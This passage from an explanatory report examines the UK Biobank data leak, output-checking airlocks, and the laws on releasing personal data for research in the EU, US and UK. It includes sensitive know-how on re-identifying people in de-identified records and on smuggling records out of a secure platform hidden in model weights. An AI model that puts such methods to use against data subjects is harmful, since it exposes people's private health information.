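By then the rest of the health service was already moving the same way. The UK Health Data Research Alliance had argued in its *TRE Green Paper* for making controlled platforms the main route to health data. In 2022 the UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* set out guidelines for making such platforms the default for NHS data. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, called the ban on downloading individual records the most important change at UK Biobank, because the old arrangement "was built on trust".

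### How an output check works

Files leaving a platform that checks outputs wait in a holding area, often called an airlock, until a staff member or a program releases them or sends them back.

A table with one row per person is the easiest to spot, and small counts are harder to deal with. If a table shows that one woman in a certain district has a rare disease, a neighbour may know who she is. UK Biobank advises researchers to hide very small counts and round the others. Researchers also have to be careful with totals. If a table shows 40 patients in total and 38 in the other categories, anyone can work out that the hidden count is two.

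Sato and O'Donovan's *Airlock* describes how Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds the genomes of NHS patients, checks all files going in or out through an "airlock". Uploads need checking because a user could bring in outside information that helps to identify people, or software designed to extract data. According to Genomics England's *Data security* page, users also may not share logins or take screenshots, and a deliberate breach can lead to a ban on their whole institution. An airlock cannot stop someone from photographing a screen, but copying half a million records that way would take a great many photographs.

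#### Staff or software

UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff to check its outputs by hand. When it suspended the platform, it emailed 28,582 researchers, or about 350 per checker. Human checkers can ask what an odd column means and use judgement about a borderline table. But they get tired, may disagree with each other, and build up a backlog when many researchers have the same conference deadline.

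The charity is therefore buying an automated system that combines the airlock, which holds the files, with a "decision engine". The engine will use AI to judge whether a file contains individual records, so that fewer files need human review. UK Biobank calls the system the first of its kind, so it has no track record. It will also have to detect data that people have deliberately disguised. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered the data before they exported it, so a check for only exact copies of the original files would have missed it.

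UK Biobank first considered a much simpler control. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, sent to volunteers in April, the chief executive promised a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A limit would have made it harder to take the whole collection at once, but a file's size is a poor guide to how sensitive its contents are. A table with 20 characters about each of 500,000 people takes up only about 10 megabytes, while a harmless summary of a genetic study may have millions of rows, one for each variant, and be far larger. A user could also get around the limit by splitting a big file into small ones.

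The planned date for the automated check has already been pushed back. In April, Collins told volunteers to expect it around the end of 2026. By June, the committee's summary gave early 2027, and its detailed timetable scheduled the decision engine to be ready in April to June 2027.

### Trained models are hard to check

Output checks were designed for tables and graphs, where a checker can see how many people each number describes. A trained model may have billions of weights, and each may depend slightly on every record, so a checker can't identify the part that came from one patient or count the people whose records affected it.

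UK Biobank's committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on individual records to reproduce them, and has asked for an urgent review of this risk. A checker could try to extract records from a model before releasing it, but this takes far more time and skill than reading a table. A dishonest user could also write volunteers' records into a model file as weights, which would look like any other long list of numbers. A model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, which is more than enough to hold half a million people's diagnoses.

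This matters more for AI than for most medical statistics. An epidemiologist usually wants to take away only a few pages of results, not the records. Someone who trains a speech model on donated voices wants to take away the model, which is the file the checker is least able to clear. The platform could keep the model and let outsiders query it a limited number of times. That would suit a researcher who wants to measure the model's accuracy, but not a developer who wants to put it in a phone.

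A platform could also reasonably release small models through the ordinary airlock and keep large generative ones inside until someone develops a convincing test. A formula that predicts heart disease from ten measurements, for example, has so few numbers that a checker can read them all.

### The slow reopening

UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April 2026 at the government's request. On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how the government expects holders of government-funded genomic data to decide on access, including applications from abroad. *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), from the UK's Health Research Authority, summarises the main elements as secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes. UK Biobank's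 own review had already reached similar conclusions, and BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the charity has promised to carry out all nine of its committee's recommendations.

UK Biobank planned to reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers would be able to run analyses but not export anything. A manual check of exports, with limited capacity, would follow later in the year, and then the automated check. This order puts security first, but researchers benefit only partly while they can see results and not publish them. According to UK Biobank's *Will the UKB-RAP be different?*, users should expect few other changes.

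UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the government bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions.

Access did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but the government and the health-data bodies had not yet given their approval. This was still the latest position in mid-November, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). A more recent invitation from the University of Manchester, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), is for a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what researchers will be able to take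 off the platform, but it gives no date for the return of access.

### How much harm could the records do?

UK Biobank knows of no one who has identified a volunteer from its data without that volunteer's active cooperation. On that basis, its committee puts the rate of identification at less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. To make identification difficult, the charity withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives locations only to the nearest kilometre, or ten kilometres in thinly populated areas.

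However, the rate includes only cases that UK Biobank learned of. The charity failed to notice public advertisements for its data, so it is unlikely to hear of a user who privately looked up a colleague.

In the known case, a volunteer gave the *Guardian* their month and year of birth and some details of a major operation, and the reporter was then able to pick out that person's hospital diagnoses. A relative, an employer or a former partner may know the same facts without the volunteer's help. If half a million births were spread evenly over 30 years, about 1,400 people would share each month and year of birth, and the details of an operation could narrow them down to one. The test shows that someone with only these facts can find a person's full list of diagnoses in a leaked file, but it involved one person, so it can't show how many others are as easy to find.

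The committee's statements are not entirely consistent. Its chairman assured volunteers that the data contains no "indirectly identifiable information", but dated diagnoses are indirectly identifiable. Elsewhere the committee accepts that a motivated person could identify someone by combining the data with public sources, though not easily. It also complains of a "lack of hard evidence" on the risk and recommends outside research that takes new AI models into account. This recommendation reflects what UK Biobank knows about the risk better than the rate of one in 500,000 does.

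#### The dispute over the review

medConfidential rejects the committee's report as neither comprehensive nor forensic, and wants most of the board and all of the current leadership to resign. Some of its complaints are easy to confirm. The committee's terms of reference cover only the sale listings, its interviews with seven executives and two volunteers took place on one day, and its secretary was UK Biobank's own lawyer. The group also objects that the review left out Yale University, which Murray's government had cited as another institution that broke the rules.

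Other complaints go further than the evidence. The figure of more than 500 postings comes from medConfidential's account of what UK Biobank admits in private. The report also discloses more about old downloads than medConfidential acknowledges, and it is the source of medConfidential's own figures on unconfirmed deletions. But because of its narrow scope, the review did not examine the accidental postings as closely as the listings. Doing so could have shown how long the files stayed online, how many people copied them, and whether the search tools found them before outsiders did. Those facts would help other publishers more than further detail about the emails sent in April. medConfidential had already complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), written a month before the listings came to light, that little had changed at the charity in three years.

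#### Checking after approval

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the listings to argue that reviewing applicants before access is not enough. They want to keep that review and add oversight for as long as anyone has the data, with activity logs tied to institutions that must answer for what happens later. Their argument is ethical, and they don't test whether continuous oversight reduces leaks.

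The UK Biobank case supports them in part. Every project behind the listings had approval, and the problems arose afterwards. But UK Biobank already had continuous oversight, at least formally. Institutions confirmed each year who had access and that they were following the contract, and staff compared publications with approved plans. Almost all of this relied on what researchers chose to tell UK Biobank, so more forms of the same kind would probably not have exposed a borrowed login. A program that detected one account in use on two computers at once might have done so, but it would have meant closer surveillance of honest users.

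Few publishers of voices or chat logs could afford a controlled platform, let alone 80 people to check what leaves it, but they could still copy the cheaper measures. A publisher can put different code numbers in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to that recipient, and search code-sharing sites for those numbers. It can also close accounts that nobody has used for a year, and ask recipients to confirm deletion while they still want something from the publisher.

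## What the law requires of those who publish personal data for research

The law requires publishers of some personal data to actually limit who gets the files, but permits anonymous download of other data. The rules for the same dataset can differ between the EU, the United States and the UK.

### The GDPR's default against unlimited access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who could be identified. It does not cover anonymous data, so anyone may publish that. De-identified records often still count as personal data, and Article 25(2) then bars publishers from making them accessible by default "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons", as quoted in PANELFIT's *Analysis of Data Protection by Default in Art. 25(2) GDPR*. The analysis gives the example of a social network whose users choose whether friends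 or everybody can see their posts.

The article sets a default that individuals can choose to depart from, as a volunteer does when she records sentences for a collection she knows anyone can download. A patient whose X-ray ends up in a dataset has made no such choice, so the hospital must restrict access unless the X-rays are anonymous. An automatic registration form is probably not enough, because it admits everybody who types in a name, and the number of recipients stays indefinite.

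Article 89 requires safeguards from anyone who processes personal data for research, but it names few of them. Researchers must use no more data than they need, and they must use data that doesn't identify people if it is enough for their purpose. The article doesn't mention committees or data use agreements. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, added some detail in draft guidelines on research that were open for comment until June 2026. According to Europrivacy, the safeguards listed in the draft include ethical oversight, secure processing environments, confidentiality arrangements and conditions for further use. All of these are easier to provide when the publisher knows who the users are.

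Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when someone processed it unlawfully. Hamburg's data protection commissioner raised this article with LAION over the abuse images in LAION-5B. A publisher who has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who use it that the person wants copies and links erased. Article 19 goes further and requires the publisher to notify each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Notifying recipients is usually impossible after an anonymous release, so a publisher who kept no list of users escapes a duty that a more careful publisher must meet. A regulator could still object that the publisher should have kept a list.

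The right to erasure has an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A small study of a rare disease might qualify, but removing one person from an index of five billion images seems unlikely to seriously impair research that uses it.

### Data that is personal for one holder and not for another

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that is important for gated datasets. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failed banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of one such bank, Banco Popular Español, to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing the names with codes that only the SRB could match to people. Some of those who had commented complained that nobody had told them comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data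 Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them.

The judges held that coded data of this kind is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the SRB still had to tell people about recipients when it collected their comments, because the data was personal for the SRB then.

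EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October, sets out the regulators' reading of the ruling. In one example, which is close to vetted access, a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records that by themselves identify nobody. Because the institute decides for itself what to do with the extracts, they are anonymous in its hands if it could not identify the patients. The hospital can still identify them, so it must keep treating the extracts as personal data. If the institute were only carrying out an analysis on the hospital's instructions, the extracts would be personal data for both.

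This could save recipients with gated access a lot of work. A laboratory that holds anonymous data has no duties under the GDPR for that data, including the duty to erase a patient's record on request. The hospital's agreement with the laboratory would then have to impose that duty.

The draft sets several conditions that many gates would fail:

- If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and the next holder may be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient too.
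- Restrictions on access count in favour of anonymity if they are "effective and permanent".
- A ban on re-identification in a contract doesn't have the weight of a ban in law. It can only support technical measures, and the publisher has to consider how strong it really is.
- A publisher should be wary of relying on a recipient's lack of motive.

The last condition conflicts with the Ontario method, which counts a lack of motive in a recipient's favour. The EDPB objects that motives are hard to prove and can change, and that people also identify others by accident.

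A publisher who allows anonymous download has to consider everyone who might obtain the file. The draft cites an earlier case about an official press release, in which the court took account of investigative journalists because they were among the release's intended readers. A publisher of open interview transcripts should therefore expect a reader with time, skill and a language model. The case for treating data as anonymous for its users is strongest when they work on a controlled platform and can't export the data. That case would have been hard to make for UK Biobank's platform before April 2026.

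Genomes are an especially hard case. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out that even if a publisher refuses to give a dataset to participants' relatives, a recipient could still use the relatives' DNA to identify someone in it. A dataset can also stop being anonymous without anyone changing it. If better tools make identification likely enough, the EDPB considers the data personal again, and whoever holds it must comply with the GDPR. The falling cost of identifying people from interviews suggests this could happen within a few years of release.

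### The digital omnibus is still a proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data by adding a test applied separately to each holder of the data. Regulators opposed this, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, agreed a position that kept the existing definition. A paper from the Council of the EU describes a plan for the EDPB to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, effectively prevents others from identifying people.

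The Council accepted a new article on AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that it would let companies process personal data to develop or operate an AI model on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

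None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Even if the AI article passes, a legal basis for training a model would not obviously permit making the training data available to anyone, because Article 25(2) applies separately.

The package would also define scientific research in the GDPR. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU law currently defines it in its operative provisions. Publishers who admit only researchers could then refer to a legal definition. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomes the idea but wants the definition to depend on how people do the research rather than on whether it promises innovation. Someone who only wants to check another team's results would then qualify more easily.

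### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will require hospitals, registries and many other holders of health data to make it available for research and certain other purposes. A public authority in each country, called a health data access body, will decide who may use the data.

An applicant describes the purpose and the data needed. If the authority approves, it issues a data permit, which lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. Applicants get anonymised data if that is enough for their purpose. If they need records of individuals, they must explain why, and they get coded records without the key that links the codes to people. Companies can apply as well as universities, whereas the EU's vetting scheme for data from online platforms excludes companies. The permitted purposes include training AI systems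 for health care.

The regulation also lists prohibited purposes. Users may not use people's data to make decisions that harm them, such as refusing someone a job or charging more for insurance. Nor may they use it for advertising or to develop harmful products, including illegal drugs and tobacco. The list concerns what users do with the data, so the authority doesn't have to predict whether a study's conclusions will offend anyone. The list would not clearly have excluded the papers on race and intelligence based on the ABCD data, unless national ethics rules did.

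Users must work in a controlled platform, which the regulation calls a secure processing environment, and may download only non-personal results. The regulation itself forbids them to re-identify anyone. If regulators adopt the EDPB's draft, this ban should carry more weight than a contractual promise not to re-identify people. An authority can revoke the permit of a user who breaks the rules and exclude them for up to five years. Patients can opt out of having their data used this way, with limited exceptions.

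Most of these rules on research apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genomic data, clinical trials and research cohorts apply from March 2031. Until the relevant rules apply, European hospitals that share records for AI research depend on the GDPR and national law. By contrast, holders of non-personal health data are expected under the regulation to offer it through open databases without restricting who uses it.

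### HIPAA: free release and the limited data set

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its main rule on medical records, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle records for them. It usually doesn't cover fitness apps or chatbots, and it doesn't apply to groups that scrape the web.

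HIPAA lets a hospital release de-identified records to anyone, without an agreement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, remarks that the point of de-identification "is legal rather than technical", since it takes data out of regulation. A hospital can de-identify records in two ways. Under the "safe harbour" method, it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, full-face photographs, voice prints, and all parts of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. Under the other method, a statistical expert must conclude that the risk of the anticipated recipients identifying a patient is very small. If anyone can download the records anonymously, the expert has to be more cautious than if they go to a single laboratory.

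Some research needs more detail than safe harbour allows. Studying whether patients admitted at weekends do worse, for example, requires real dates. HIPAA's limited data set may keep dates, ages, towns and postcodes, but not names, street addresses or other direct identifiers. A hospital may share it only for research, public health or its own health care operations, and only with a recipient who signs a data use agreement. The recipient promises to protect the data, report misuse, hold any subcontractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

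| | De-identified data | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|
| Date of admission | Year only, under safe harbour | Full date |
| Place | State; first three digits of the postcode if enough people live there | Town and full postcode |
| Permitted purposes | Any | Research, public health, health care operations |
| Agreement | None | Required |
| Anonymous download | Allowed | Not allowed |

Safe harbour is easy to apply because it is a list, but a hospital can work through the list without assessing how easily someone could identify a patient from the rest of the record. A doctor's note about a patient who fell from a church roof during a televised wedding could meet the list's requirements once the software has removed the names and dates. The "actual knowledge" condition helps if the hospital realises that the story is recognisable. But the US health department has advised that knowing about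 re-identification studies doesn't amount to actual knowledge about a particular dataset, so knowing about the tests on the Anthropic interviews wouldn't by itself bar a hospital from publishing its notes.

HIPAA alone would probably have allowed anonymous download of the Boston chest X-rays, so PhysioNet's vetting was a choice and not a legal requirement.

### American limits on who abroad may have the data

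Since 8 April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

The thresholds for "bulk" data are lower than the word suggests. They count the people covered over 12 months:

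| Kind of data | More than this many Americans |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voice prints | 1,000 |
| Health data | 10,000 |
| Financial data | 10,000 |

The rule bans selling such data to people it covers, licensing access to them, and similar commercial transactions. A US company that sells to other foreign buyers must make them promise not to resell the data to anyone the rule covers. Suppose an American company sells recordings of 5,000 people's voices for training speech software. It can't offer them to anonymous customers, because it has to know whether a buyer is, for example, a subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Blocking Chinese internet addresses wouldn't be enough, since the subsidiary may be in Singapore.

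The rule is aimed at commercial transactions, and the Justice Department explained that it doesn't restrict research collaborations in which nobody pays or gives anything else of value for the data. The rule also exempts work under federal grants and excludes data that is already lawfully available to the public, including through open repositories. A researcher who posts 200 genomes for anyone to download is therefore probably safer under this rule than one who licenses them to a Chinese institute for a fee. A publisher with a free click-through agreement is somewhere in between, because the ban mentions "licensing of access", although the surrounding words suggest a commercial deal.

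Banning sales but not publication is strange if the aim is to keep genomes away from foreign governments, which can download open files like everyone else. The reasons are practical, since a ban on publication would affect ordinary science and raise free speech questions, and a ban on sales is easier to enforce.

NIH went further with its own repositories. From 4 April 2025 it barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access data, which includes dbGaP and the ABCD Study. The ban applies even though no payment is involved, and it excludes a Chinese university however good its project or security record. Because the ban depends on an institution's location, repositories have to verify applicants' affiliations. The researcher in China who faked a post at an American university in 2024 would have got past a rule that relied on what applicants wrote.

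The country restriction doesn't cover data that NIH offers openly. Such a restriction works only if someone checks who is downloading the data, so if officials extend it to more kinds of data, they will have to end anonymous download for those kinds. For now, American publishers can still avoid the restriction by releasing data freely to everyone, which doesn't protect the people whose information it contains.

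### The UK regulator on open and limited release

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, including Article 25(2). In March 2025 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published new guidance on anonymisation. Under the guidance, the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's, which is broadly the approach the Court of Justice took later that year.

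Under the guidance, publishers who release data openly must make it very unlikely that anyone who tries could identify people in it, because they can't control who sees the data or what other information it is combined with. Publishers who release data to a limited group can consider who the recipients are, what else they know and which controls apply to them, so they can share richer data. The guidance keeps the motivated-intruder test from 2012, which is most demanding for open release because the intruder could be anyone.

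Suppose a charity has transcripts of 300 calls to a helpline. If it deletes the names and posts the transcripts online, a caller's sister may recognise the story. The charity could instead let one university team read them on a computer without internet access and ban copying. The sister would never see them, and the charity could reasonably argue that the transcripts are anonymous for the team. The charity would still have to follow data protection law as long as it could identify the callers.

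British law also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. The defences include one for people who test how well the de-identification works. Unlike a contract, the ban applies to someone who downloads a file anonymously and has agreed to nothing. It will have little effect on people in other countries or those who keep the re-identification secret. For genomes, the government's 2026 guidance encourages holders to use controlled platforms in any case.

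### What a publisher may release openly

The table gives the usual position, leaving aside promises that the publisher made to the people in the data.

| Dataset | EU | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that nobody could trace to a person | Open | Open | Open |
| De-identified hospital records | Gate, unless anonymous for anyone who might get them | Open if HIPAA's standard is met; agreement for a limited data set | Gate, unless they pass the motivated-intruder test |
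| Individual genomes | Gate in nearly all cases | Gate at NIH, closed to six countries; no general ban on free release | Gate in nearly all cases |
| Voices that people donated for open release | Open, if donors understood the choice | Usually open | Open, if donors understood the choice |
| Scraped images with faces and names | Disputed | Usually open under federal law; some states differ | Disputed |

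Lawyers disagree most about the last row. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, regulators take the position that the GDPR applies to personal data on public web pages as it does elsewhere. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* concludes that asking for consent is effectively impossible, which leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis. To rely on it, a scraper must have a legitimate aim, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that people's interests don't outweigh that aim.

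The second and third conditions are harder to meet for anyone who publishes a scraped dataset for anonymous download than for a company that keeps the data to itself. The publisher would have to explain why a gated release wouldn't serve researchers nearly as well. LAION's decision to put its new index behind a form makes that harder to argue. However, a regulator should give some weight to the outside audits that open release allows.

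The draft gives publishers little direct help because it leaves out organisations that scrape data and only hold it for others, without intending to train models themselves. LAION has both held scraped data for others and trained models, so it isn't clear whether the draft covers it. The draft does cover developers who reuse a dataset that somebody else scraped. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that the scraper and the developer are each generally responsible for their own processing, unless they decided on its purposes and means together.

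A scraper can hardly avoid collecting some information about people's health, religion or sexuality, and the GDPR forbids processing such data without a specific exception. The EDPB suggests that a 2019 ruling about search engines might excuse a developer who collects it by accident, if the developer takes measures to avoid collecting and disseminating it. A developer can try to filter such data out and keep the rest private, but someone who posts the whole collection for download, as CommonPool's curators did, is disseminating whatever the filters missed.

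Some industry lawyers think the regulators ask too much. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) finds that the regulators acknowledge the practical difficulties but don't always account for them in their requirements. Campaigners worry that the law will become too permissive. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group, calls the Council's proposed AI article "digital expropriation" and argues that it would let companies use almost any personal data they can get hold of. If he is right about its scope, openly downloadable collections of personal data would become more useful to AI companies, and the people in them would have to find out about each company before they could object.

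In the United States, disputes have mostly concerned particular kinds of data. California's privacy law, like those of many other states, exempts much information that is already public. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they scan a person's face geometry, and people there have sued companies for making such scans from photographs posted online. An American group could therefore lawfully publish a list of image links, while a company that downloads the images and measures the faces without consent breaks Illinois law. A developer in the EU who downloads the same list needs a legal basis under the GDPR, whatever the American publisher's licence permits.

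## What access conditions cost research

When publishers restrict a dataset, whether or not the law requires it, some researchers wait months for the data and others never get it. Most of the figures come from medicine and genomics, so they are only a rough guide to how restricting chat logs or voice recordings would affect research.

### How long vetting takes

The most concrete waiting times appear in the data-access notes at the end of papers, and they vary widely across three cancer studies. *Integrative analysis of KRAS wildtype metastatic pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a fast committee at BC Cancer in Canada. *Genomic and immune landscape Of metastatic pheochromocytoma and paraganglioma* gives a slower timetable for CNIO, a Spanish cancer centre. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* gives the slowest, for the Netherlands Cancer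 Institute.

| Committee | First response | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| BC Cancer | 3–5 business days | Data within 3 business days of a signed agreement |
| CNIO | Within 2 weeks | Final decision within 4 weeks |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute | 4–6 weeks | 4–6 months in total, including the agreement |

These are the institutions' own estimates, and CNIO promises only to try to meet its deadlines. At the Dutch institute, most of the wait comes after the first response and includes the time to draft and approve a transfer agreement. BC Cancer's last three days start after the agreement is signed, so its figures exclude any negotiation.

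Researchers who apply for restricted data describe long waits. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) draws on the experience of Treehouse, a childhood cancer project in California. Its researchers spent months finding a dataset, getting permission, accepting its terms, downloading it and checking its quality before they could tell whether it was useful to them. *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* reports interviews with researchers who knew of only two quick ways to get data, which were to use open databases or those belonging to their own institution or collaborators. When those failed, they turned to restricted archives such as dbGaP and found the process frustrating. But they also struggled to find suitable data, often relying on web searches or word of mouth, and removing access restrictions wouldn't solve that.

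The delays get worse when a project needs many datasets. Broes and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers would need more than 100,000 tumour samples to catalogue the genes that drive cancer in at least 2 per cent of patients. Few institutions have close to that many, so researchers have to combine collections. If a project needs ten datasets and has a 90 per cent chance of approval for each, its chance of getting all ten is about 35 per cent, assuming the committees decide independently. The project also has to wait for the slowest committee. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* describes a project whose partners each had a different access procedure. The steps were unclear enough that the team had to consult data owners, lawyers and public authorities.

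Refusal rates are harder to find than waiting times. The figure from the British trials unit, which rejected four of 103 requests, is a rare exception and is more than ten years old. *Controlled Access under Review* notes that some genomic databases publish so little about their procedures that outsiders can hardly evaluate them. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that access conditions do little harm to research, because people who expect a refusal or can't spare six months may never apply.

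### Do researchers use restricted data less?

*An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data from participants* describes an open release of cancer patients' genomes in Texas and cites an earlier study for the claim that researchers use controlled databases less often than open ones. That fits what the interviewed researchers said about where they look first, but it doesn't show that access controls cause the difference.

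Publishers tend to restrict the most sensitive data, such as whole genomes or records of rare diseases, and fewer people have the skills or reason to study it. The participants' consent may also rule out many projects. An open dataset may be popular because it is small, well documented and useful for teaching. Even if its publisher restricted access, it might still have more users than a restricted collection of tumour genomes.

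Counting users is also difficult. *Genomics and Privacy*, by Greenbaum and colleagues, compared the open Personal Genome Project with the restricted data of the International Cancer Genome Consortium. In *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, the consortium's access office objected that they seemed to have compared the number of people who viewed one project's website with the number of research projects approved by the other. The office was defending its own access process, but the objection is sound. A website visitor may never use the data, while one approved project may involve a dozen researchers for three years.

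A better test would follow a dataset whose access condition changed, alongside similar datasets whose conditions stayed the same. LAION-5B moved from anonymous download to a form in 2024, but LAION removed millions of entries at the same time, and the report of abuse images had probably put some researchers off. A publisher with many comparable datasets could run a cleaner experiment by randomly assigning each one automatic or manual approval, then counting the papers that use it. No one seems to have done this.

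### Data "available on request"

Some data can be obtained only by writing to the researcher who holds it. Many journals accept papers whose authors promise to share their data with anyone who makes a reasonable request. Gabelica and colleagues tested these promises in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (2022). They asked for the raw data behind 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share it. Only 123 authors, or 6.9 per cent, provided it in a usable form.

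Most of the others never answered. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports that authors ignored 86 per cent of the requests in that study, so only about 7 per cent replied without supplying usable data. Committees can be slow, but applicants can normally expect a decision.

Smaller studies found much the same. For *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, researchers randomly sampled 157 articles published between 2009 and 2015 and emailed 38 authors who had indicated that their data was available. Sixteen replied and six sent data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covered 130 trials, half published before medical journal editors adopted a policy on data sharing and half after. The researchers obtained data for four trials, two from each period. None of the five teams that had promised data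 on request could be reached, and all four datasets came from teams that had made no public promise.

Researchers may find it easier to ignore requests from strangers running a study than from colleagues in their field. For *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, researchers wrote from Gmail accounts to authors who had published in *PNAS* or the *Nature* group's journals, and 54 per cent replied, a far higher reply rate than Gabelica's. Some recipients later said that the request's vague wording had made them hesitate. The 54 per cent counts replies rather than datasets received, so it can't be compared with Gabelica's 6.9 per cent.

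Access by email depends on one person, and access to manually approved gated datasets often does too. Depositing the data in an archive with its own staff reduces that dependence. In *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018) checked 47,593 papers from 2014 to 2016 in a journal that prefers such deposits. Only about 20 per cent of the papers' data statements pointed to a repository, though practice may have improved since.

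### Who is left out

*Genomics and Privacy* observes that open data places almost no burden on anyone, whether in a big research centre or a small laboratory. Access conditions burden some researchers more than others. ICGC, for example, required researchers to get approval from an ethics board before applying. A university has such a board, but a freelance journalist or a company of three people would usually have to find one willing to review the project.

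UK Biobank accepts companies as well as universities, but an institution must show a track record of legitimate health research, which a new company can't have, however able its founders. Individuals must belong to a recognised research organisation, so independent researchers are excluded and students depend on a university for access. UK Biobank also excludes institutions in countries under British, American or EU sanctions, regardless of how careful their scientists are.

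*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* raises a concern about undefined "qualified researcher" tests for access to brain data. If the criteria aren't written down, applicants have to learn them from people who have already succeeded. A large university has an office that has filed many applications and knows what committees like to read, but an applicant from a small college in a country with few approved institutions has to guess. A committee in doubt may rely on the reputation of the applicant's employer.

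How much this matters in practice is unknown, because measuring it would require committee records of similar applications from different kinds of institution. Loose criteria can also help outsiders. A committee with some discretion could admit a journalist who has a secure computer and a good plan, but a strict list of job titles would exclude her. Written criteria would be fairer if they described what an applicant must be able to do, such as store the files securely, and gave people without an employer another way to take responsibility for the data.

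Anonymous download does not give everyone equal access. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making part of an AI system available and making it accessible, which also takes money, hardware and technical skill. They consider the Pile, a text dataset of 1,346 gigabytes, relatively easy to store. UK Biobank's genome sequences take up petabytes, so most small laboratories could not keep a copy even if they could download one anonymously. A controlled platform lets these laboratories rent computing time instead of buying storage. For data of that size, a platform may exclude fewer people than anonymous download would, if its fees are reasonable and its vetting admits small laboratories.

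### Replication and outside audits

Restricted access can prevent replication, as the surgical study shows. Its researchers wanted to reanalyse 130 published trials but had no data for 126 of them. An error in one of those 126 could easily go unnoticed.

Time limits on access can make it harder to check finished research. CNIO makes its data available for one month after approval. UK Biobank's contracts usually last three years, after which researchers must delete any records they have downloaded. These rules reduce the number of copies that could leak. But if a reader finds a possible mistake four years after a project began, the original team may have to apply again to check its own work. UK Biobank partly makes up for this by requiring researchers to return their results, which other approved users can then examine.

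Auditors of AI training data face a harder problem, because many companies don't offer their datasets to anyone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists privacy-preserving third-party access to datasets as an unsolved technical problem. The aim is to let outsiders learn about the data without unacceptably compromising the privacy of the people in it. An auditor could, for instance, send the company a program that counts passport numbers and get back only the total. The company could then no longer cite privacy as a reason to refuse all scrutiny.

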